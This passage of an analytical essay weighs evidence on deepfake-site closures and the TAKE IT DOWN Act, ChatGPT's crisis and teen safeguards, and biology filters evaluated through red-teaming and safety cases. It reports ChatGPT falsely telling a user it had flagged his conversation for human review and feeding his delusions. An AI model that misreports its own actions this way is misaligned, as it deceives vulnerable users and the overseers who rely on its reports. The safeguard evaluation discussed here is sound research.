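The estimated effect is 40 extra posts. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given about 52, because it would have included growth across the whole site. But the method can't remove growth that affects only deepfakes. If someone releases a better face-swapping tool in the same week as the event, the imitation stays at 120, so the estimated effect of the event also includes any extra posts caused by the tool.

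Synthetic control doesn't produce an ordinary margin of error, so researchers use placebo tests. For each of the other subforums, they pretend the event happened there, build an imitation of that subforum from the rest, and measure the gap between the two. Some imitations never fit well, so the researchers divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If an imitation was typically off by 5 posts a week before and 40 after, the ratio is 40² / 5², or 64. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also dropped any placebo whose imitation fit much worse before the event than the deepfake subforum's did.

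The p-value comes from ranking these ratios. After exclusions, 4chan had ten boards in the ranking, and its request board had the highest ratio. If the event had no effect and each board was equally likely to come first, the request board would do so one time in ten, so the p-value is 0.10. A larger rise in posts there would not have lowered it, but adding more comparison boards could have.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro nevertheless mark the 4chan result as significant, because they do so for any result that reaches the lowest possible p-value. By that rule, coming first out of two boards would be significant, with a p-value of 0.5. The 4chan result is better treated as suggestive.

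### Where posting grew

The study's main estimates compare each subforum with its imitation over the 23 weeks. A "new contributor" is someone who had not posted in the previous two months.

| Site and subforum | What rose or fell | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
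| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increase on Website A is large, equal to about half of the roughly 1,500 posts its deepfake subforum averaged each week over the study. The subforum's rules allow only fakes of reasonably well-known people, so nearly everything posted there is the kind of material the researchers wanted to count.

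The 4chan figure looks much larger because it includes replies. Threads on the request board averaged about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts would be about 280 extra threads. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and found that 86% were requests for fake sexual images of someone, often a girlfriend, coworker or classmate. If the extra threads were typical, they would include about 240 more requests a week. That would still be a serious increase, since most of the victims seemed to be private individuals.

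Website B provides the weakest evidence of movement from MrDeepfakes. Its "AI-generated" category covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of invented women. MrDeepfakes was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, so its users' posts would have fit better under "Fakes" or "Celebrities", where posting did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that users may have changed their tags to avoid attention, but then some of the rise in "AI-generated" posts would be relabeling. The timing is also odd, because posts in that category dipped slightly until mid-June before rising sharply, whereas people who had just lost their usual site would presumably have looked for another within days.

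### More growth than MrDeepfakes had to lose

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts on sites that stayed open and did not subtract the posts that stopped when MrDeepfakes closed. A camera study would make the same omission if it counted crime in the surrounding streets but not under the cameras. Suppose a closure ends 300 posts a week and adds 200 a week to other sites. A study of the other sites would show an increase, even though total posts had fallen by 100 a week.

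The paper does include a figure that allows a rough check. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of 134 a week. If everyone who posted there had moved to Website A and kept posting at the average rate, their posts would account for less than a fifth of the estimated gain of 737 posts a week on that site alone.

This comparison is rough because 134 is a lifetime average, and MrDeepfakes may have been much busier by 2025 than in its early years. Posts also vary in size, and a single post on Website B can hold a few images or thousands. Weekly post counts also leave out another effect of the closure, which took years of old material offline at once. People may still have been watching that material.

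Still, MrDeepfakes would have needed more than five times its average activity to supply all of Website A's growth. The gain is probably mostly due to something else, like the drop in crime in Montevideo's unmonitored districts, which was too large to be a side effect of cameras elsewhere. The obvious explanation is that AI tools were making deepfakes easier to produce. Better tools would increase posting in a deepfake subforum but not in subforums for vintage or amateur pornography, so the imitation based on those subforums would not reflect the increase.

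The closure could then have reduced deepfake posting below what it would otherwise have been, even as the total rose. It could also have increased posting, for instance if news coverage introduced more people to deepfakes. The study can't show which happened. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that there was "clear net growth" because each of the three sites had more activity during the study than MrDeepfakes had in its lifetime. But the sites could have had that much activity without growing at all if they had already been large for years.

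### An early rise, an outage and two events at once

Posting on Website A began to diverge from its imitation in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before either the House vote or the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law. They also mention Britain's Online Safety Act, which required many sites to complete a risk assessment by March 16.

To check, they reran the analysis as if the event had happened on March 16. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, while the ratio used in the placebo test rose from 79 to 635. They take this as evidence that the main result is robust. But moving the date also removes the early weeks of growth from the "before" period, which makes the imitation look like a better fit and raises the ratio. This would happen whatever had caused the growth. The new analysis confirms that something changed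 in the spring, but gives no further reason to think the law or the closure was responsible.

The 4chan estimate has a different timing problem. The whole site was offline from April 14 to April 25, and the House voted three days after it returned. Posting on the request board and its synthetic control didn't return to the earlier trend until about May 19. The request board had less posting than its synthetic control before the outage and more afterward. Some requests may have piled up while the site was down. That backlog could hardly have lasted until September, but the outage might also have changed which users came back, and some boards may have recovered more fully than others. The method assumes that no such disruption affects the comparison group.

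Even with perfect timing, the study could not separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, and the two could have had opposite effects. If the law deterred people who had been making 200 posts a week on Website A, while former MrDeepfakes users added 300, weekly posts there would rise by 100. Anyone who attributed that rise to the law would wrongly conclude that it had failed to deter people.

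The study's data also end on September 30, 2025, about six months before the first conviction under the Act and almost eight months before platforms had to remove images on request. The study therefore could not test whether the 48-hour rule works. Website A may be a poor place to look for an effect anyway, because the researchers found no way to request removal there and traced its infrastructure to Belize.

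### Bans that shrank communities

Studies of banned online communities have sometimes found that total activity fell, even counting the replacement site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined two forums on the discussion site Reddit, r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who called themselves involuntarily celibate. Reddit accused r/The_Donald of hosting violent comments and stopped most of its users from posting. It also banned r/Incels. Leaders of each community then moved it to a separate website. The researchers collected posts from each community's last 120 days on Reddit and the 120 days that followed.

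| Community | Users on Reddit | Users on new site | Posts on Reddit | Posts on new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2,954,705 | 2,670,797 |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,053 | 410,903 |

The number of people posting fell by 52% in one community and 87% in the other, but total posts fell by only 10% for r/The_Donald and rose by 15% for r/Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report a significant reduction in posting for both, but they tested daily activity for a sudden break at the time of the move. A sharp drop followed by regrowth would fit both sets of figures.

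The people who moved had already been the most active members on Reddit, which explains why the average user of the new sites posted more. When the researchers matched accounts by username, they found that these people posted less than before. The r/The_Donald users who remained became more hostile, but r/Incels users mostly didn't change significantly. A smaller, angrier group may still do less harm overall, but counting users isn't enough to establish that.

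This study has the opposite gap to the MrDeepfakes study. It counts activity on the site that imposed the ban and on the official replacement, but it would miss a former r/Incels member who joined some other forum.

*The Great Ban* (2024) summarizes a study which found that Twitter's bans of several abusive influencers also reduced activity and toxicity among their supporters, although a minority became much more active and toxic. Other bans have achieved less. In 2022, several technology companies withdrew services from Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organizing harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that some users moved to Telegram and soon returned to the forum.

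Displaced users can also change the communities they join. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examines how four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020 affected Voat, a smaller rival. In the earlier waves, so many newcomers arrived that they bypassed the established members of general-interest communities. By the later waves, toxic behavior was normal there and new arrivals fit in easily. An evaluation that counted only how many banned users moved would not measure the effect on existing Voat users.

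The closest parallel to MrDeepfakes may be the closure of two large sites for sex advertisements in 2018, two weeks after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Zeng, Danaher and Smith, whose work Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarize, found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased at sites outside American jurisdiction. Measuring violence is more informative than only counting posts, because violence is a harm the laws were supposed to reduce.

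Deepfake users may move to a new site more easily than members of a community do. Members of r/Incels went there partly for each other's company, so a new site without most of the old members was worth less to them. Someone who wants a fake video of an actress needs only a site that hosts it, and Website A already had 2.7 million registered users. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake community. These are reasons to expect displacement, but measuring it would still require counts from both the closed site and the places its users went.

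### Enforcement of the Act

Prosecutors began using the Act's criminal provisions before the removal rule took effect. *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Office of Rep. Salazar, 2026) reports that the first conviction came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty. He had used more than 100 AI models to make and distribute sexual images of women and minors. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. His crimes also included threats of violence, so the length of the sentence doesn't show how much the new law added.

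In June 2026, the US government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of deepfakes of famous women. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first domain seizure under the Act. French authorities used evidence from the American investigation to make an arrest in Nice. Researchers could study where the sites' users went, but they would again have to separate the effect of the seizure from that of the removal rule, which had come into force about three weeks earlier.

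The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026. According to the FTC, platforms must remove the reported image and any known identical copies, and each violation can cost them up to $53,088. The next day, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offered "nudify" tools and appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. By July, its actions consisted of guidance, consumer material and warning letters, according to ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026). In September, it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which asks victims to report platforms that missed the deadline.

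Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 large platforms in the week before the deadline and found some reporting mechanism on all but Apple's App Store. This is weak evidence of compliance, since a company can publish a form and ignore the reports.

X did almost exactly that in the audit by Qiwei and colleagues, where it acted on copyright claims but ignored reports of non-consensual nudity. The audit was small, with 25 AI-generated nudes of fictional people in each group, but *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that every copyright claim succeeded within 25 hours. The contrast suggests a legal duty could make a large difference. Repeating the audit with X's new TAKE IT DOWN form would test that directly. Even a perfect result would apply only to images that someone had found and reported,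 and victims would still have to search for copies on other sites.

The Act could also cause platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that short deadlines, large fines and legal protection for mistakes all encourage platforms to delete first. She worries that they will remove political speech and consensual images posted by sex workers. More removals would therefore be poor evidence that the law was working unless someone checked what the platforms had removed.

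The removal rule covers published images, but it does not stop companies from advertising tools that make them. Senators wrote in a November 2026 letter to Meta that the Act "has not resolved" the spread of such advertising (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). They cite the research group AI Forensics, which linked 444 apps to more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January. Some of the apps showed their sexual deepfake features only to users who arrived from an advertisement, which hid the features from Apple's and Google's reviewers. Meta said it had identified just over 3,000 advertisements linked to the network's web domains and had already removed most of them. The two counts may use different definitions, but a high removal rate based on Meta's figure could cover only about 4% of the advertisements the researchers found.

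## ChatGPT's protections for people in crisis and for teenagers

Limits on sexual deepfakes are meant to stop users from harming others, but when a user tells a chatbot about wanting to die, the user is the one in danger, and a refusal may leave them without help. OpenAI has therefore focused since 2025 on improving ChatGPT's replies and involving other people, such as parents. Its published figures measure the quality of those replies, not the number of injuries or deaths.

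### What OpenAI has added

In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some chats that showed acute distress to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI said these models follow safety guidelines more consistently. By late October, OpenAI had also retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The retraining aimed to make ChatGPT better at noticing distress, calming the conversation and pointing people to a crisis line or a professional.

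A request can look harmless on its own but worrying in light of an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for this problem. These are short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in a later conversation.

Other measures involve people outside the chat and work only if they have been turned on. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's, block ChatGPT during set "Quiet Hours" and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk situation. Teenagers can undo the link, but their parents are then notified, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. Users can also name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact in a crisis. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's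 hard to find* that someone in crisis might struggle to set this up.

ChatGPT for Teens, launched on August 18, 2026, is a set of filters, prompts and settings for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a review from the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, lists features including a filter for sensitive content, reminders to take breaks and a tutoring mode for homework. In its rules for users under 18, OpenAI also instructs ChatGPT not to encourage emotional dependence. Because some teenagers register as adults, OpenAI tries to predict each user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT.

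### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), and 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million people. Because these conversations are rare, small detection errors could greatly distort the estimate. If the detection system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The system will also miss some people who are in danger.

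OpenAI also reported a large drop in replies that don't fully follow its own guidelines for the situation. It measured the drop in real conversations, in automated tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic, and in clinicians' ratings of replies.

| Topic | Fall in real conversations | Fall in automated tests | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
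| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated figures are calculated from OpenAI's pass rates. On suicide and self-harm, for example, the pass rate rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns are based on comparisons with an earlier version of GPT-5.

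All nine figures show improvement, but the 89% and 94% probably overstate it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built those two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Regression to the mean can then exaggerate a new model's improvement, just as it can make cameras look effective in car parks that have just had a bad year. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%.

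The figures for real conversations avoid this problem, but OpenAI reported only the relative reduction. A 65% reduction could take unwanted replies from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The clinicians' ratings are probably the best guide to quality, although they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people guessed at random.

OpenAI published newer results in May 2026. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies "improved by 50%". Where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% on the default model of the time. These percentages measure a rise in good replies, so they can't be compared with the earlier fall in bad ones. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut unsafe ones by three-quarters, or from 20% to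 30%, which would cut them by only an eighth.

The May score rose by half, so it must have started at 67% or lower. In October, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, so the May test must have been harder or measured something different. The two announcements therefore don't establish a trend.

All of OpenAI's tests score ChatGPT's reply and don't measure what the user does next, such as whether they call a friend.

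### Outside tests with simulated users

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in TIME, reported on new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but poor at referring people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pattern that month. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a checklist of what a good reply to each should contain. Three AI models then graded the replies of 25 models, including some from OpenAI. The median model satisfied 71.4% of the checklist, weighted by importance, and the best satisfied 88.4%.

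When a model recognized the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step toward help 35.3% of the time, but most of these incomplete conversations did offer a route to human help. The researchers read 200 of them and found that only 5.5% offered no route at any point, which is about 2 in every 100 conversations where the model recognized the crisis. Another 12.5% had offered a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one scored.

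Rein and colleagues also found a filter that responded to the wrong signal. One model returned no text in 34.2% of conversations in which distress was escalating, but in 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewards refusals would have counted all of these empty responses as successes.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) looked for harm that builds up over a conversation. One AI model played users with conditions such as depression or psychosis and tried to draw out a bad reply. The study paired each of 30 user profiles with each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 (not worrying) to 10 (clearly harmful).

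Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the worst. Claude models both played the users and graded the replies, which could have favored Claude. With GPT-5 in those roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9, but the researchers didn't repeat this check for the other chatbots. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

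Replies tended to get more worrying as a conversation went on. In 482 conversations, the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply with a calmer one and let the chat continue. Replies over the next five turns were less worrying by an average of about 0.4 points. This somewhat supports intervening early, as OpenAI does when it moves a distressed user to another model, but the effect was modest and the users were simulated.

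Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through the API that software developers use, so their results don't cover the alerts, safety summaries and other protections that OpenAI adds in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave the research organization Transluce special access to study how API and app access differ. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer versions responded significantly better when the crisis was obvious but still sometimes struggled with stories and role-play about suicide. These findings give outside support to OpenAI's claim that replies have improved.

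### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the product itself, on accounts registered to teenagers. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. ChatGPT generally refused to help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but it was less reliable at directing people to help. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The replies to those 201 changed as follows:

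| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals. The miss rate was 26% (100% minus the 74% in the table), up from 23% before the launch. If each prompt were an independent trial, that three-point rise could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in the share of replies naming a hotline is less likely to be chance, with an interval from about 1 to 19 points. For suicide and self-harm alone, 88% of replies included some resource before and after the launch, but fewer named a hotline afterward.

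ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch, which may matter as much because it needs to ask questions to find out how urgent the danger is. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterward, only 13% did.

The teen features may not have caused any of these changes, because OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between July and September, as the Institute acknowledges. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have provided a comparison group.

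*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings, saying its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both accounts could be true, because the number of displays would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them discussed suicide, even if ChatGPT were less likely to show the information in each conversation. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often ChatGPT displays hotline information per crisis conversation.

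The sharpest disagreement concerned parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour.

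The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute answered that some test accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. The accounts that produced alerts had both a long history and a completed link, so either explanation could fit. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by linking a new account, leaving it unused for a day and then making a first disclosure.

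The test of age prediction was also too short to show that it fails. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing about middle school and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never turned on the teen protections. OpenAI told Fried that prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protections in the meantime, though weaker than the full set. The test does show that a 13-year-old can spend a week without the full protections.

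The Institute and OpenAI sometimes disagreed about what a feature was for. Teenagers can leave the tutoring mode during hours their parents have set, which the Institute counted as a failure and OpenAI called intentional. Quiet Hours, by contrast, are meant to lock teenagers out, but testers got around them by changing the device's time zone.

The Institute fears that ChatGPT for Teens will give parents false confidence, but it is too early to call the alerts security theater. A dozen or so accounts, some not fully linked, can't show that alerts never work, and nobody has measured whether the alerts that do arrive prevent harm.

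### Flagging a message and acting on it

In May 2025, Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT ended after nearly a month, during which ChatGPT had convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed more than a million words of transcripts. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

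Those flags came from Adler's later analysis, and nobody has established whether OpenAI was running the same tools on live chats in May 2025. If it wasn't, OpenAI could have detected the problem with tools it already had. If it was, detection alone didn't protect Brooks.

When Brooks complained, ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review as "a high-severity incident". This was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot flag conversations for review. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and his next two attempts also got generic answers. Brooks had warned the company directly and in plain English, but he saw no sign that anyone acted on the warning.

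Detection can also fail. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because the detection system underestimated how serious it was. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but produce more false alarms. If two-thirds of flags were false, as in the example above, alerting families after every flag would produce two false alarms for each real one, and parents might soon stop reading the alerts.

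An accurate alert can also do harm. One of the Institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Other teenagers might stop confiding in ChatGPT, or open an account their parents don't know about, if they learned that it could send alerts.

Even a good detection system can help only a few teenagers if most of their parents don't receive the alert or don't act on it in time. Suppose the system detects 80% of teenagers in serious danger, 30% of those have a linked parent, and half of those parents read the alert in time and manage to help. The alerts would then help 12 of every 100 teenagers in serious danger. Improving detection to 100% would raise that only to 15, while doubling the number of linked parents would raise it to 24.

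### What the person would have done otherwise

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before she died but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT may have taken the place of one of them, who could have stepped in, or she may never have told anyone else, which would make the chat the only chance to direct her to help. No one can tell from the chat which is true, and among many users each will be true of some.

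In the Institute's test, the share of replies that advised involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. This is encouraging, and the advice is good, but the test couldn't measure whether teenagers would follow it because it didn't involve real teenagers.

A chatbot that refuses to talk about suicide may help fewer people than one that keeps talking. Suppose that supportive replies get 10 in every 100 people in crisis to contact someone who can help. The company then switches to refusals, and half the users leave for a chatbot with poor safeguards that gets only 2 in 100 to do so. Even if the refusals work as well as the old replies for those who stay, the number who contact someone drops from 10 to 6, though the company's own records would show fewer bad replies.

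Careless chatbots are easy to find. The lowest-scoring model in Rein and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, satisfied 41% of the checklist and only 20% of the items about recognizing the crisis. But none of these studies followed people from one chatbot to another, so we don't know how many switch to a careless one.

Conversation with a chatbot can also help. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarizes a trial that randomly assigned 210 adults to a waiting list or to four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. Depression symptoms fell by about 51% in the Therabot group. Part of that fall might have happened without the chatbot, and a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they aren't getting treatment.

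A 2026 meta-analysis in the same summary combined 38 randomized trials with 7,401 participants and found a smaller benefit, an effect size of 0.31 for depression. At that size, the average chatbot user does better than about 62% of people without one. Of the 39 trials in the review, 35 had a high risk of bias, and the depression results showed signs of publication bias. A separate study found no substantial benefit three months later.

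These trials can't show that ChatGPT helps people in a suicidal crisis, because Therabot was a research system monitored by clinicians who could intervene, and the trials measured symptoms rather than suicide attempts. But they do give reason to doubt that every distressing conversation a safeguard cuts short would have ended badly.

### Which outcomes researchers could link

OpenAI has only part of the information needed to measure harm. It can see which accounts received a safeguard and when, and it could record whether a user tapped a link to a crisis line. The rest is in the records of crisis lines, hospitals and the offices that register deaths. California will require operators of companion chatbots to report counts of crisis referrals, which are much easier to collect but are only proxies for harm.

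Privacy is the main obstacle to matching ChatGPT conversations with hospital records. Hospitals generally can't give a company identifiable patient records without the patient's consent or special approval for research, and OpenAI would need a very good reason to share conversations about suicide with names attached. Asking users for consent would solve part of the problem, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, and a teenager might need permission from the parent they are hiding the problem from. If users heard that their chats were being matched with hospital records, some would stop confiding in ChatGPT, which would change the behavior being studied.

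Adults could instead agree to take part when they are well. An independent research body could then match their accounts with health records and give OpenAI only group totals, without reading any conversations. For some questions, researchers wouldn't need to match individuals. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, and if it staggered the next safeguard by region, researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among teenagers in regions with and without it. Those visits are far more common than suicides, which are so rare that even a meaningful drop could go undetected. The comparison would also include teenagers who had moved to another chatbot, if they still lived in the same region.

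## Filters against help with biological weapons

Unlike hospital visits for self-harm, epidemics started by lone attackers are too rare for a count of them to show whether a chatbot's safeguards work. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. GovAI equates the increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

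Suppose a safeguard cut the annual probability of an attack from 1.0% back to 0.15%. The chance of a decade without an attack would rise from about 90% to 98.5%, so such a decade would be likely whether or not the safeguard worked. Statisticians would need about 300 years without an attack to reject the 1.0% figure at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers therefore estimate the risk from four parts that they can study separately: how many people try, how much a model helps them, how much a safeguard hinders them, and how much damage a successful attack would do. But errors in these estimates multiply. If each estimate is 50% too high, the final figure is about five times the true value.

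### How the filters work

Developers usually combine several protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training changes its answers without removing the underlying knowledge. They therefore also run automated filters, called classifiers, on requests and answers. Some developers also reserve certain abilities for verified users.

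It's hard to decide what a biology filter should block, because much legitimate research resembles weapons work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the germ the vaccine protects against. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that most were harmless. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter to allow more everyday health, clinical and educational questions. The filter still blocks "dual-use" requests, which could serve either medicine or weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

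A user blocked by Fable 5's filter still gets a response, but from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology. Part of the filter's benefit therefore depends on the gap between the two models, which was small on one test of virology knowledge. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, scored 0.59. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher, 0.59 to 0.56. Human experts averaged 0.22. The gap may be wider on other tasks, and Opus 5 can refuse dangerous requests itself, but a user sent to the weaker model may still get expert-level help.

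### What developers report about them

Anthropic says the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This is good for legitimate users, but switching the filter off would have eliminated fallbacks entirely, so outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests each version missed to judge the update. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content.

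Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This figure doesn't show how often the filter blocks sessions about biology, because most people don't ask a chatbot about biology. If 4% of sessions touched on the subject and the filter blocked every one, 96% would still have had no biology fallback.

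In the September system card, Anthropic lists its other protections, including a bug bounty (payments to people who report weaknesses), plans for responding quickly when a safeguard fails, and security against theft of the model. It judges that together they make the risk of a catastrophe from known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". The card has a section on how well the filters against cyberattacks resist attempts to defeat them, but lists no matching section for biology. Anthropic explains its judgment in separate risk reports, one of which covers how available highly effective attacks on its safeguards are and how it fixes them.

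OpenAI's claims are more general. It reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to defeat its safeguards significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it trained Astra to be more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. It also says Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. These comparisons cover many kinds of misuse and only measure improvement over an earlier model, so they don't establish how much protection either model gives against biological weapons.

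*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an article on the AI Lab Watch blog from about August 2025, found that Google DeepMind had disclosed much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost no information about the safeguards, and didn't even mention that the company used classifiers to block dangerous answers. The article rated the evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic as decent, but not a full argument that their models were safe.

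### From effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what a fuller argument could look like. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Half of the paper's six authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which also published a plain summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The developer in the paper is imaginary, so the paper doesn't show that any real safeguard works.

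The developer first measures how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. Specialists write dangerous requests that represent the steps toward an attack. A "red team" hired to defeat the safeguards then tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. Red-team members should be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for, earn bonuses for succeeding and own no shares in the company. Otherwise the safeguards might look strong only because nobody tried hard enough to defeat them.

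Filters and account bans need separate tests. A developer would learn little about its filters if it kept banning the red team's accounts, so it lets the testers continue. To the time they take, it adds the time a real attacker would have lost to each ban. A second team measures that lost time by trying to get around the identity checks.

The developer then converts effort into risk. The attackers in the paper are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The basic formula is:

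risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

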